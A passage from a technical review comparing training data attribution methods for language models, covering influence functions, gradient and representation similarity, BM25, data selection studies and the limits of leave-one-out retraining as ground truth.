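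The negligible correlation between raw gradients and the Hessian-based method is odd, because the corresponding rankings agreed closely on BERT. This pair also has high CKA (similarity between the methods' document vectors) and high predictability. As explained in the previous section, this combination suggests that the direction of the correlation changes between queries, tasks or models.

BM25 and the attention summary are a different kind of exception, because their document vectors had relatively high CKA but their rankings agreed weakly. Document length might explain this. Longer documents produce larger attention maps and tend to get higher BM25 scores against every other document, because BM25 sums scores over their words. Large vectors can dominate CKA, so it can be high even when the two methods rank documents differently for a query.

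The low agreement between groups was stable across models. Schoenegger and Roth fitted a statistical model to the alignment scores and dropped either the base model or the dataset from it. The share of variance explained fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in every case. They describe alignment between groups as task-dependent in their abstract but as largely invariant to task in their results section, and these small effects fit the second description better.

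### Does agreement on pairs explain similar performance?

In earlier studies, gradient and similarity methods ranked documents differently but often did about equally well on practical tasks such as finding misleading training examples. Schoenegger and Roth suggest this is because the methods agree on which of two documents matters more, even if they disagree about the full ranking, and many tasks need only this kind of agreement.

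Their own figures give this suggestion little support. An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a Kendall's correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative. At that level, the two methods still disagree about the order of roughly 35 of every 100 random pairs, even after the test has reversed one ranking where this improves the match. Gradient methods paired with hidden states or embeddings do no better. The clearest example of low correlation with high predictability comes from comparing raw gradients with the Hessian-based method, and both use gradients. The puzzle concerns how gradient methods compare with similarity methods, where predictability is also low.

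The test also measures little about how methods rank the documents that most tasks use. If a task uses the top 100 of 1,000 documents, only about 1% of random pairs contain two of those documents, and about 81% contain none. Two methods could therefore share most of their top 100 and still have an unremarkable accuracy. Their rank-biased overlap should then be high, but it is weak between parameter-space and representation-space methods.

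A more likely explanation is that many different documents can have the same effect on a model. A sentiment classifier may learn equally well from several hundred different positive reviews, so two methods could choose separate sets with the same effect. The removal results on BERT are compatible with this explanation but do not test it. Schoenegger and Roth also leave their own hypothesis untested, but propose that future studies compare tasks that depend to different degrees on local and overall agreement, and check whether predictability forecasts performance on each.

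Based on the measured accuracies, they advise anyone who wants a substitute that needs less compute than a given method to choose one from the same group. For example, one could use the substitute to narrow down the candidates before running the original method.

### Influence functions against BM25

Anders and colleagues address the narrower question of whether BM25 finds the same documents as an influence function. They used Gemini to write 100 short prompts, such as "Renewable energy sources include", and checked them by hand. Six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters completed the prompts. BM25 and an EK-FAC influence function then separately ranked 100,000 documents, using each prompt and its response as the query. Computing the influence scores for OLMo2-1B took about an hour per prompt on 16 V100 GPUs, which limited the size of the experiment.

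For OLMo2-1B, the two methods had 11% of their top 100 documents in common. The overlap was larger when one of the lists could go deeper:

| Depth of the second list | BM25's top 100 found in the influence list | Influence's top 100 found in the BM25 list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| 20,000 | about 80% | about 65% | 20% |

The paper's main finding is the asymmetry between the two middle columns. Documents that BM25 ranks highly tend to rank fairly high by influence, but many influential documents rank low under BM25. The difference was statistically significant at nearly all depths for OLMo2-1B. It was largest for Qwen3-1.7B and smallest for Gemma3-1B, where it disappeared somewhere between ranks 5,000 and 6,000.

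Part of the asymmetry may come from ranking influence by absolute score, which brings in documents that made the response less likely.

The overlap in the top 100 fell from 11% with EK-FAC to 1% with plain gradient dot products. An estimator that treats curvature more simply than EK-FAC gave an overlap between the two. Anders and colleagues take this to mean that better influence estimates agree more with BM25. That may be right, but they tested the three estimators on only one model, and agreement with BM25 cannot itself show that an estimator is better.

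They then tested whether one method could filter documents for the other. For each query, they mixed the top 100 documents from one method with 100 random documents and scored them all with the other method. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a retrieved document scores higher than a random one and is 0.5 by chance. Influence separated BM25's documents from random ones with an AUC of 0.83, while BM25 separated the influential documents with an AUC of only 0.63.

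Anders and colleagues conclude that retrieving candidates with BM25 and refining them with influence is promising. The 0.83 supports this only in part, since it shows that BM25's candidates tend to be more influential than random documents. A filter has to keep the most influential documents, and the 0.63 is the relevant figure for that. If BM25 kept 1,000 of the 100,000 documents for refinement, it would lose 72% of the influence function's top 100. Even if it kept 20,000, it would lose about a third.

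#### Were the models trained on these documents?

The 100,000 documents are a random sample from DCLM, a large public collection of filtered web text, and Anders and colleagues cut each one to 300 tokens. Their stated aim is to trace outputs to training data, but they don't say which of the six models were trained on DCLM.

OLMo2-1B was probably trained on many of the sampled documents, because its developers took most of the pretraining text from DCLM. Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are harder to judge, since their developers have not released the training corpora. The paper doesn't identify the training data for the two GPT-2 models, which come from an earlier study of a training method. It also doesn't check whether individual sampled documents were in any model's training set.

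Gradient scores can also be computed for text outside the training set, so comparing the rankings is still valid for all six models. But for most of the models, the top documents are not known to be sources of the response.

### Why the two studies seem to conflict

The findings of Schoenegger and Roth and those of Anders and colleagues are more compatible than their summaries suggest. Schoenegger and Roth report low alignment between groups of methods, while Anders and colleagues report that their two rankings "agree significantly".

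Most of the difference comes from what counts as agreement. An 11% overlap is far above chance among 100,000 documents, but it would be barely above chance in Schoenegger and Roth's pools of 1,000. Anders and colleagues also avoided correlations over the whole ranking, so their paper has none to compare with Schoenegger and Roth's.

The document pools differ in variety as well as size. A random sample of the web covers almost every subject, and most of its pages have nothing to do with a prompt about renewable energy, so the top-ranked documents of two methods that can both detect the subject will overlap far more than by chance. In a sample of only mathematics problems, the documents all share a subject, so agreement has to come from finer distinctions.

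The gradient scores also differ, since Anders and colleagues rank by absolute influence and Schoenegger and Roth appear to rank by signed scores. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) separates disagreement caused by specification mismatch, where methods measure different quantities, from disagreement caused by approximation error, where they estimate the same quantity with different accuracy. Signed and absolute influence are different quantities, so comparing them is a specification mismatch. The paper's controlled experiments show that changing the specification can change the ranking for the same query, even if the calculation is exact.

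The curvature estimates raise the problem of approximation. Schoenegger and Roth use a shortcut from an earlier method, DataInf, which replaces the gradient $g$ of a document with

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(g-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g\cdot g_i}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\,g_i\right)$$

Here $g_1,\dots,g_n$ are the gradients of the training documents and $\lambda$ is the damping constant. Each term in the sum removes part of the component of $g$ that points along one training gradient. The fractions removed along all mutually perpendicular directions add up to less than 1, so the formula can nearly cancel one direction or shrink many slightly, but it cannot strongly shrink many. EK-FAC has no such limit because it rescales each direction separately, so two methods called "influence functions" can treat the same gradients quite differently.

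The two studies are most comparable when they use the plain gradient dot product, and with that score both find little agreement between gradient and lexical methods. Anders and colleagues find only 1% overlap with BM25, and Schoenegger and Roth find weak alignment. The comparison is imperfect because Schoenegger and Roth use BM25 only indirectly.

Anders and colleagues' comparison with BM25 cannot show whether gradients agree with representations, because BM25 is a lexical method. They deliberately exclude embedding methods and leave them for future work. BM25 can't stand in for those methods either. In Schoenegger and Roth's comparison, lexical and embedding methods predict each other better than any other two groups do, but still less accurately than methods within the same group can.

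### Which training examples do the methods select?

Some other direct comparisons come from research on data selection. Here the query is a set of examples from a target task, and the method chooses training examples that should improve performance on that task. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compares selections of 10,000 examples by three methods. LESS uses gradients, RDS+ uses the model's hidden states, and the third uses embeddings. The hidden-state and embedding selections had more in common with each other than either had with the gradient selection. LESS also chose shorter texts for every target task. In these results, the main division is between gradients and representations, as in Schoenegger and Roth's groups, although the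 queries are whole tasks rather than single outputs.

*DeGMatch* (2026) shows another difference, in how far the selection depends on the query at all. For each of five mathematics benchmarks, every method chose 10,000 examples from the same pool of 93,733. The paper then compared each method's five selections with one another:

| Method | Mean Jaccard index between selections for different benchmarks |
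|---|---|
| LESS | 0.64 |
| GIST | 0.52 |
| TSDS | 0.42 |
| RDS+ | 0.19 |
| DeGMatch | 0.15 |
| TAROT | 0.11 |
| Random selection | 0.056 |

For two selections of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.64 means that they share about 78% of their examples, while 0.19 means about 32%. LESS therefore selected largely the same examples for every benchmark, while RDS+ selected mostly different ones. These figures imply that the two methods differed on roughly a fifth or more of each selection, on average, so they cannot have agreed closely on every benchmark. The real difference may be much larger.

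This does not hold for every gradient method, however. DeGMatch also matches gradients, after removing influences unrelated to the target, and its selections vary slightly more between targets than those of RDS+. According to the paper, less overlap between targets does not make a selection better. Several of these benchmarks consist of competition problems, so some overlap is reasonable.

Gradient methods can also disagree because they use different parts of the network. *LESSER* (2026) selects data with gradients from the output layer alone, while LESS uses gradients from more of the network. Across four models and five target tasks, the two methods selected substantially different examples. Output-layer gradients reproduced much of the ranking from full gradients, but reproducing all of it generally required information from much of the network. But on BERT, influence functions for the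 last layer gave nearly the same ranking as those for the top five layers. The close agreement among gradient methods in 2021 may therefore depend on the model and the task.

### How much does agreement vary between queries?

Agreement varies widely around the average. Anders and colleagues calculated rank-biased overlap between influence and BM25 for each of their 100 queries and found almost complete agreement for some queries and none for others.

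For the prompt "Renewable energy sources include", the top three documents from the two methods matched closely. For "If you look closely, you will notice", the two sets did not resemble each other at all. The results may differ because the first prompt has a definite subject with its own vocabulary, while the second could introduce almost anything. Two examples are not enough to establish this, and Anders and colleagues did not sort their prompts by subject or type.

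Other queries fall in between. For "A cat's favorite activity is usually", BM25 and the influence function ranked the same document first, but three of BM25's top 20 documents were outside the influence function's top 100, and seven of the influence function's top 20 were outside BM25's top 100. For the prompt about opening a locked door, BM25 ranked a document about Scrum, a way of organizing software projects, third, while the influence function ranked it 9,772nd.

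Schoenegger and Roth give a closer view of the variation for representation-space methods. Using fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3, they took single documents as queries and retrieved the five nearest documents by raw gradients, RepSim, one embedding model and BM25. For each pair of methods and each dataset, they looked for the query with the most overlap and the query with the least. The table gives the number of shared documents, out of five, for the query with the most:

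| Methods | Fact tracing | Mathematics | Code | Reading | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and embeddings | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradients and RepSim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradients and BM25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Embeddings and RepSim | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Embeddings and BM25 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| RepSim and BM25 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

These are the best cases, so we can't infer from them how much the methods agree on a typical query. But they show that gradient and representation methods can pick almost the same documents, since sharing three or four documents out of five in a pool of 1,000 is not plausibly due to chance.

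Gradients and BM25 rank different documents highly. Two unrelated rankings of 1,000 documents share at least one of their top five for about one query in 40. If the search covered hundreds of queries, it would probably find a shared document even if the methods were unrelated. The single document they share in four of the five datasets is therefore no evidence of agreement.

The queries on which gradients and representations agree most have many very similar documents in the dataset. For one query from the general instructions, gradients and RepSim shared four documents, and every document either method retrieved was a refusal in almost the same words. For one coding query, gradients and embeddings shared four documents, and all the retrieved documents set the same programming task. Both kinds of method probably rank such near-copies highly when they exist.

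Where the overlap was smallest, the methods seemed to rank documents by different features. For another query from the general instructions, RepSim returned five documents with the same kind of task and response format as the query, while the gradient method returned three documents about safety and two with no apparent connection to the query. On mathematics, the embedding model found problems on related subjects, while the gradient method in one case found problems whose solutions broke the work into steps in the same way as the query. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) similarly finds that gradient similarity reflects the answer's format more than the task's content.

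Which method finds the intended documents can depend on the kind of query. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests whether influence methods retrieve training text with a chosen grammatical or factual property, and uses BM25 as a baseline. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", every document BM25 retrieved had the right property, but at most 30% of the influence methods' top documents did. BM25's list could therefore have shared no more than about 30% of its documents with any influence method's list. For sentences built on "there is" or "there are", the influence methods reached 86% and BM25 did worse. BM25 matched the best influence method on one other construction and did worse in all remaining cases, including factual queries.

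## Why do the two families rank documents differently?

Parameter-space and representation-space scores both depend on how similar the model's activations are for the query and the document. Parameter-space scores, which use gradients, multiply this similarity by the similarity between the model's errors on the two texts. The errors can point in unrelated or opposite directions even when the activations are nearly the same, so a document can rank high in representation space and low in parameter space.

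### How a gradient splits into activations and errors

A transformer consists largely of linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix. At token $t$ of document $z$, let $a_t(z)$ be a layer's input activation. Let $\delta_t(z)$ be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. As Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, the gradient for the layer's weights $W$ is a sum over tokens:

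$$\nabla_W\,\ell(z)=\sum_t\delta_t(z)\,a_t(z)^\top$$

Taking the inner product of this matrix with the same matrix for the query gives

$$\nabla_W\,\ell(q)\cdot\nabla_W\,\ell(z)=\sum_s\sum_t\big(a_s(q)\cdot a_t(z)\big)\,\big(\delta_s(q)\cdot\delta_t(z)\big)$$

where $s$ runs over the query's tokens and $t$ over the document's. Each pair of tokens contributes its activation similarity times its error similarity. The full gradient dot product adds up these sums over all the linear layers. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, show that influence functions, representer points and TracIn all have this general form: a similarity between two examples, multiplied by terms for how strongly the loss depends on the model's output.

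Representation-space methods keep only a version of the first factor. The connection is closest in the output layer, which turns the final hidden state $h_t$ into word probabilities, so that $a_t=h_t$. For texts of $T_q$ and $T_z$ tokens, the mean-pooled score is

$$\bar h(q)\cdot\bar h(z)=\frac{1}{T_qT_z}\sum_s\sum_t h_s(q)\cdot h_t(z)$$

This is the output layer's gradient dot product with every error similarity replaced by the same constant.

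RepSim keeps only one token pair, the last token of each text, and that pair may not contribute to the gradient at all. In a left-to-right model, the activations at the last token affect only the prediction of the next token. If the training text has no end marker after its last token, the loss doesn't include that prediction, so the error signal at the last token is zero in every layer.

### Opposite answers to the same question

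Suppose the query asks whether a tomato is a fruit, and the response is "yes". A training document asks the same question in slightly different words but answers "no". Just before the answer, the model's activations on the two texts have a similarity of 0.9, and the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each.

The error signal in the output layer is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With "yes" first and "no" second, this signal is $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ for the query and $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ for the document. Their inner product is −0.5, so this pair of tokens contributes $0.9\times(-0.5)=-0.45$ to the gradient score.

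Hidden-state similarity at this position is 0.9, so the document ranks high by that measure. The gradient score marks it as harmful, because a training step towards "no" makes "yes" less likely. If the document's answer had been "yes", the gradient score would have been +0.45, but the similarity would still have been 0.9, since activations before the answer cannot depend on it. RepSim compares states at the end of the text, so its score can reflect that the answers differ, but not that the difference is harmful.

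In one example, Yeh and colleagues took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and looked only at the gradient for the embedding of the word "not". The input to the embedding layer is the identity of the word, so activation similarity is 1 for a shared word and 0 for two different words. Any variation in this gradient between examples that contain "not" once must therefore come from the error signals.

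In the first example, "I do not like him" follows from "I think he is very annoying". Its gradient similarity was 0.34 with an example in which "I do not like to read" follows from "I think reading is very boring". The similarity was −0.12 when the same sentence about reading was paired with "I do not hate burying myself in books", which contradicts it. It was −0.05 with an example that uses "not" in "not only … but". The error signals thus carried information about both the label and the context of "not".

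### Documents the model has already learned

The error signal also shrinks as the model learns a document. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Language models are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and show that

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\;\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

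The cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by the confidence factor, $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. The log-odds gradient with respect to the scores that the model turns into probabilities always has a length between 1 and $\sqrt2$. The length of the cross-entropy gradient is therefore almost proportional to $1-p$, and close to zero for a token that the model predicts with near certainty.

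In the tomato example, a document with the answer "yes" scored 0.45 when the model gave that answer a probability of 0.5. If the model had already learned this document and gave its answer a probability of 0.99, the score would fall to 0.009. The hidden state contains no such factor, so RepSim could still rank the document first.

Whether the low gradient score is a mistake depends on what it is meant to estimate. It accurately reflects that another training step on a well-learned document would change the model very little. But the document may have had a large effect earlier in training, when the model still assigned its answer a low probability, and a score from the final checkpoint does not measure that effect. TracIn can recover part of it by summing scores over earlier checkpoints.

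The factor also weights tokens within a document differently, because each token has its own $p$. Suppose a page about *Middlemarch* contains the author's surname, which the model predicts with a probability of 0.99, and an arbitrary catalogue number, whose first digit it predicts with a probability of 0.05. The confidence factor is 0.01 for the name and 0.95 for the digit, so the digit has far more weight in the document's gradient. Cosine similarity doesn't correct this imbalance, because it rescales the whole gradient by the same amount.

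Yu and colleagues, who test attribution on CATT, a benchmark of invented facts, therefore compute gradients from the log-odds at each token. TRAK also starts from log-odds gradients, but its last term, $1-p_i$, reintroduces a document-level version of the factor.

### Gradient length and curvature

Even without the confidence factor, some documents have much longer gradients than others. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a few examples from a target task, and reports that response length strongly affects gradient length. Each example's loss is an average over the tokens of its response. The gradients of different tokens partly cancel in this average, so long responses tend to have short gradients. A plain dot product therefore favours short responses, whatever their content.

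Xia and colleagues compared selections for three benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions; TydiQA, which asks questions about a passage in nine languages; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks with worked answers. The table gives the average length of the selected examples:

| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 11.3 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
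| Gradient cosine | 15.1 | 44.4 | 101.2 |
| Random | 105.4 | 105.4 | 105.4 |

LESS uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product to reduce this bias toward short responses. On TydiQA and BBH, Llama-2-7B did slightly worse after fine-tuning on data selected by dot product than on randomly selected data. The bias depends on averaging the loss over tokens. If the loss were summed instead, long responses would tend to have larger gradients, and the dot product would favour them.

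Hidden-state similarity at the last token involves no average over the response, so it has no corresponding bias.

Curvature changes both factors of the score. K-FAC approximates a layer's curvature as $A\otimes S$, with $A$ built from activations and $S$ from error signals. Leaving damping aside, the inverse acts on the two factors separately, and the layer's influence score becomes

$$\sum_s\sum_t\big(a_s(q)^\top A^{-1}a_t(z)\big)\,\big(\delta_s(q)^\top S^{-1}\delta_t(z)\big)$$

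The matrix $A^{-1}$ gives less weight to activation patterns that are common in the training data and more to rare ones. BM25's IDF term does much the same for words. This may help explain why Anders and colleagues found that EK-FAC overlaps more with BM25 than plain gradient dot products do. RepSim makes no such correction, so patterns that occur in almost every text can strongly affect its ranking.

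Curvature can also offset the confidence factor, $1-p$. In a two-class logistic model, a document adds curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so its curvature shrinks along with its gradient as $p$ approaches 1. Along a direction that no other document affects, dividing the gradient by the curvature cancels $1-p$, and the document keeps a substantial score. Damping limits this effect by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature. Once the curvature is much smaller than $\lambda$, the gradient is divided by roughly $\lambda$, and $1-p$ no longer cancels.

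### The choice of layers

The factorisation applies to each layer separately, and the activation factor measures something different in each. In the word-embedding layer, it depends only on whether two tokens are the same word, so the gradient score is a lexical score weighted by error similarity. In the output layer, it compares final hidden states, as representation-space methods do. A gradient score can therefore be closer to a lexical score or a representation-space score, depending on which layers are used.

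In a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four classes, Yeh and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Gradients from late layers therefore distinguish less clearly between examples. They also tend to cancel out during training. Many examples have large gradients for the same weights but in opposite directions, so each example gets a large score even though the weights hardly change.

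To test whether this cancellation matters, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples ranked most helpful using each layer, then retrained the model. The score for the correct class fell by an average of 0.077 with the first layer's ranking and only 0.016 with the last layer's. They caution that the cancellation may not occur in models that generate text.

In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined layer choice in a generative model, the version of OLMo with 1.2 billion weights. They used another model to paraphrase 988 prompts and responses from OLMo's fine-tuning data. For each paraphrase, they checked whether gradient cosine picked out the original from five candidates with similar wording. The full gradient succeeded 99.3% of the time.

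In a harder version, OLMo wrote a new response to the paraphrased prompt. The full gradient's accuracy then fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. This fits the factorisation, since a paraphrased response keeps many of the original tokens while a new response can replace most of the tokens that produce the error signals.

The choice of weights mattered much more in this version:

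| Weights | Accuracy with new responses |
|---|---|
| Small subset chosen by greedy search | about 36% |
| MLP gate matrices, average over layers | 25.6% |
| Word-embedding layer | 23.1% |
| Full gradient | 21.8% |
| Attention value matrices, average over layers | 19.8% |

Early and late layers generally did better than middle ones. The greedy search repeatedly added the weight matrix that raised accuracy most. It seems to have used the same queries to choose the matrices and measure the result, so 36% is probably an overestimate. Random projection doesn't offer the same improvement because it approximates the full gradient, including the parts that make retrieval worse.

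These figures don't show which layers best predict influence, because the test counts only the original example as correct, and another candidate might have had more effect on the new response.

### Answer format or reasoning skill?

If error signals matter this much, two examples with the same kind of answer could have similar gradients even when their subjects are unrelated. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026) tests this by varying the task and the answer format independently. Its authors took questions from five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code. They rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats:

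| Class | Formats |
|---|---|
| Binary judgement | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choice of four options | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d |
| Structured text | JSON, a standard data format |

This gave 35 datasets, and the authors computed gradients for 64 examples from each. They then took the average cosine between the gradients of two datasets, $\hat c(A,B)$. Gradients vary more within some datasets than others, so they divided this average by the typical similarity within each dataset:

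$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the average cosines between different examples in the same dataset.

Datasets from different benchmarks with the same class of answer format had an adjusted cosine similarity of about 0.4. For datasets from the same benchmark with different classes of format, it was about 0.0, no higher than for datasets that shared neither. This pattern held across eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights. Sharing a format also produced higher similarity than sharing a task at every training stage tested, from early pretraining to instruction tuning.

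The factorisation suggests that the rankings differ because activations and error signals can vary separately. Two mathematics questions may produce similar activations, but if one is answered with a letter and the other with "true" or "false", their error signals favour unrelated tokens. Two multiple-choice questions on different subjects can both shift probability from ordinary words to option letters, even when the correct letters differ.

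The gradients of the word-embedding and output tables were left out to keep shared answer tokens from producing the similarity. This precaution is incomplete because the error signals in all the remaining layers still start from the answer tokens. The similarity between formats with different symbols, such as A–D and 1–4, is better evidence that shared tokens are not the only cause.

The measure also averages over whole datasets, which can hide matches between individual facts. When two datasets contain the same 64 questions in different formats, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs of examples match a question with itself. Even if each of those pairs had a cosine of 0.5, they would raise the unadjusted average by less than 0.01. The experiment therefore shows that gradients don't group examples by task, but it doesn't rule out that they can be used to find another example about the same fact.

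This contradicts how Xia and colleagues interpret LESS. They write that it "goes beyond surface form cues" to find training examples that use the reasoning skills a task needs. They illustrate this with a Bengali question about a passage. BM25 and hidden-state similarity ranked other kinds of Bengali task first, a missing-word exercise and a hate-speech classification. LESS's top-ranked example was an English question about a passage.

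In this case LESS didn't depend on matching the language, but it might have depended on the answer format. The answers to the Bengali and English questions are both years (1905 and 1998), so the example fits both interpretations.

Xia and colleagues also report better results from training on the selected data. After fine-tuning on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, Llama-2-7B scored as follows:

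| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| Random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |

These gains show that LESS chose useful examples, but not why they were useful. Training on the right answer format can by itself raise a benchmark score, as *Form Over Content* acknowledges.

They also classified the answers in the selections that Xia and colleagues had released. Each selection contained more of the target's own format than the pool did:

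| Target | Answer format | Share of pool | Share in selection relative to pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times |
| BBH | Step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times |

The bias is consistent, but the ratios can make it seem larger than it is. Option letters were so rare in the pool that they still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection. Length changed more. Long answers made up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of that selection, so most of the selected answers were short ones of various kinds. This agrees with the average length of 15.1 that Xia and colleagues found for MMLU, and it means gradient cosine still favours short responses when the target's answers are short.

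The BBH result is less certain because it depends on the rules used to identify step-by-step reasoning. Those rules detected it in only 6% of the examples from a source made up of step-by-step answers. Counting that whole source as reasoning lowered the ratio from 2.4 to 1.7.

Format is the better-supported explanation for average gradient similarity between fine-tuning datasets, because only the controlled experiment separates format from task content. The gradient scores may still be right about influence, since learning the expected format does lower the loss on the query. The result may not extend to pretraining documents, most of which have no separate answer, or to influence functions, which include a curvature correction that the experiment left out.

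## Can leaving out one training example and retraining serve as ground truth?

Leave-one-out retraining can serve as ground truth for small models whose training has only one solution. It is a poor test for neural networks because removing one example usually changes the output less than changing the random seed does. It also shows no effect for a document if the model can learn the same thing from another document.

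To run the test, a researcher retrains the model without one document and records the change in the query's loss. After repeating this for many documents, the researcher correlates the changes in loss with the attribution scores. The test uses only the scores that an attribution method produces, so it applies to both parameter-space and representation-space methods.

Each removed example requires at least one full training run. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which is small for a language model, on 2.4 million rows of text. One run took 9.8 hours. At that speed, leaving out each row in turn would take about 2,700 years with a single random seed.

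### Exact tests on handwritten digits

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the complete test on small models in *dattri*, a paper on an attribution library of the same name. They trained two models on 5,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST: a logistic regression with 7,840 weights and a small neural network with about 110,000. They then retrained each model 5,000 times, leaving out a different image each time, and compared the results with attribution scores for 500 test images.

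On the logistic regression, every method tested did better than chance. Influence functions did best, except for one approximate version, and TRAK came close when it averaged over 10 or 50 models. On the neural network, no method worked well.

This failure could mean that the scores were wrong or that the measured effects were unreliable. A suitably regularised logistic regression has one best setting of the weights, and retraining always leads back to it. A neural network has many good settings, and which one training reaches depends partly on randomness. Several of the same methods beat chance on neural networks when the test used models trained on random halves of the data, so their scores contained some information. Deng, Li and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out correlation is less informative for neural networks.

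The benchmark doesn't include plain hidden-state similarity, so it cannot show which family of methods comes closer to the true effects.

### Retraining noise

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) treats the effect of a training example as a random quantity that varies between training runs. It found that variation from the initial weights and the make-up of the batches often hides the effect of a single example. Few pairs of training and test examples showed a consistent effect across runs, and the paper recommends trusting attribution scores only for those pairs.

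Averaging over many runs estimates the expected leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between the mean loss with the document and the mean loss without it. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise. If the standard deviation of the loss on a query across seeds is ten times the document's effect, an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the 5% significance level requires about 1,600 runs with the document and 1,600 without it.

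Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) show how much the number of examples removed matters in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, which introduced SOURCE. They retrained models on random subsets of the data and correlated the outputs with the summed scores of the examples in each subset. When each subset leaves out only one example, the sums differ only by that example's score, so this becomes a leave-one-out test. They retrained on each subset 5 to 100 times, depending on the task, and averaged the results.

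The correlation fell sharply when only one example was removed, for both the representation-space method (hidden-state similarity) and the parameter-space methods (TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE).

This drop in correlation must come from noise in retraining, from document effects that are not additive, or from both. Without them, the expected (Pearson) correlation would be the same however many documents each subset left out, even if the scores had errors. Noise is a likely cause, because removing half the data changes the output much more than removing one example does, while the variation between seeds probably stays similar.

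Another way to deal with noise is to fix the initial weights, the batch order and every other source of randomness. Removing a document then has a single definite effect on that training run. *MAGIC* (2025) calls this single-model attribution and predicts the effect of random deletions almost perfectly. But these predictions apply to one run, and a document that lowered the query's loss in that run might raise it in another.

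### When two documents state the same fact

More training runs can't fix the problem of redundancy. Suppose documents A and B both state that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, and either one is enough for the model to learn it. The loss on the question about the author might then look like this:

| Training data includes | Loss on the query |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 |
| Only A | 0.2 |
| Only B | 0.2 |
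| Neither | 3.2 |

Each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero because the other is still there, but removing both raises the loss by 3. The zeros correctly measure the effect of removing one document, but they are misleading as evidence of where the model learned the fact.

This distorts the evaluation of both families. If A and B have the same wording, they have identical gradients and hidden states, so any method based on either gives them equal scores. The leave-one-out test then penalizes a method that ranks both at the top, even though they are the only two sources of the answer, and favors one that ranks them alongside irrelevant documents.

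The opposite problem arises when the model can answer a query only by combining two documents. Suppose one document gives the town a company is in, another gives the country the town is in, and the query is which country the company is in. Removing either document might raise the loss by 3, and removing both might also raise it by 3. The individual effects then add up to 6, twice the effect of removing the pair.

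Additive scores, such as those from influence functions, cannot represent either case. Scores of zero for A and B correctly predict the effect of removing either one but not both, while scores of 1.5 each correctly predict only the effect of removing both. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) argues that summarising a group by one combined response hides differences between its members, and reweights clusters of members to improve the estimate.

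Shapley values instead average a document's effect over every order in which the documents could join the training data. Whichever of A and B comes first lowers the loss by 3, and the other lowers it by nothing, so each document gets 1.5. Estimating these values usually requires retraining on many subsets, which is why Deng, Li and colleagues left such methods out of their benchmark.

A researcher who knows which documents are redundant can remove them all at once. *Under the Influence* does this for grammatical constructions by removing every sentence that its filter identifies as containing a given construction, then retraining.

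### A passage that a model learned and then lost

Few studies have directly measured one passage's effect on a language model during pretraining. Speck and Shepard did so by training 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, each on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, with eight random seeds and four versions of the data for each seed. The versions differed only in the batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate peaked. Each batch had 256 rows of 1,024 tokens.

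One version, called the twin, kept the original batch. In each of the other three, a prepared row replaced one of the 256. The prepared rows were identical except for a passage of 194 tokens:

- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in as the Beatles' drummer and whose full name occurs four times in the training data
- an invented account of Gizmo Harrington, supposedly a session pianist for the Beatles, whose full name never occurs there
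- random keyboard characters

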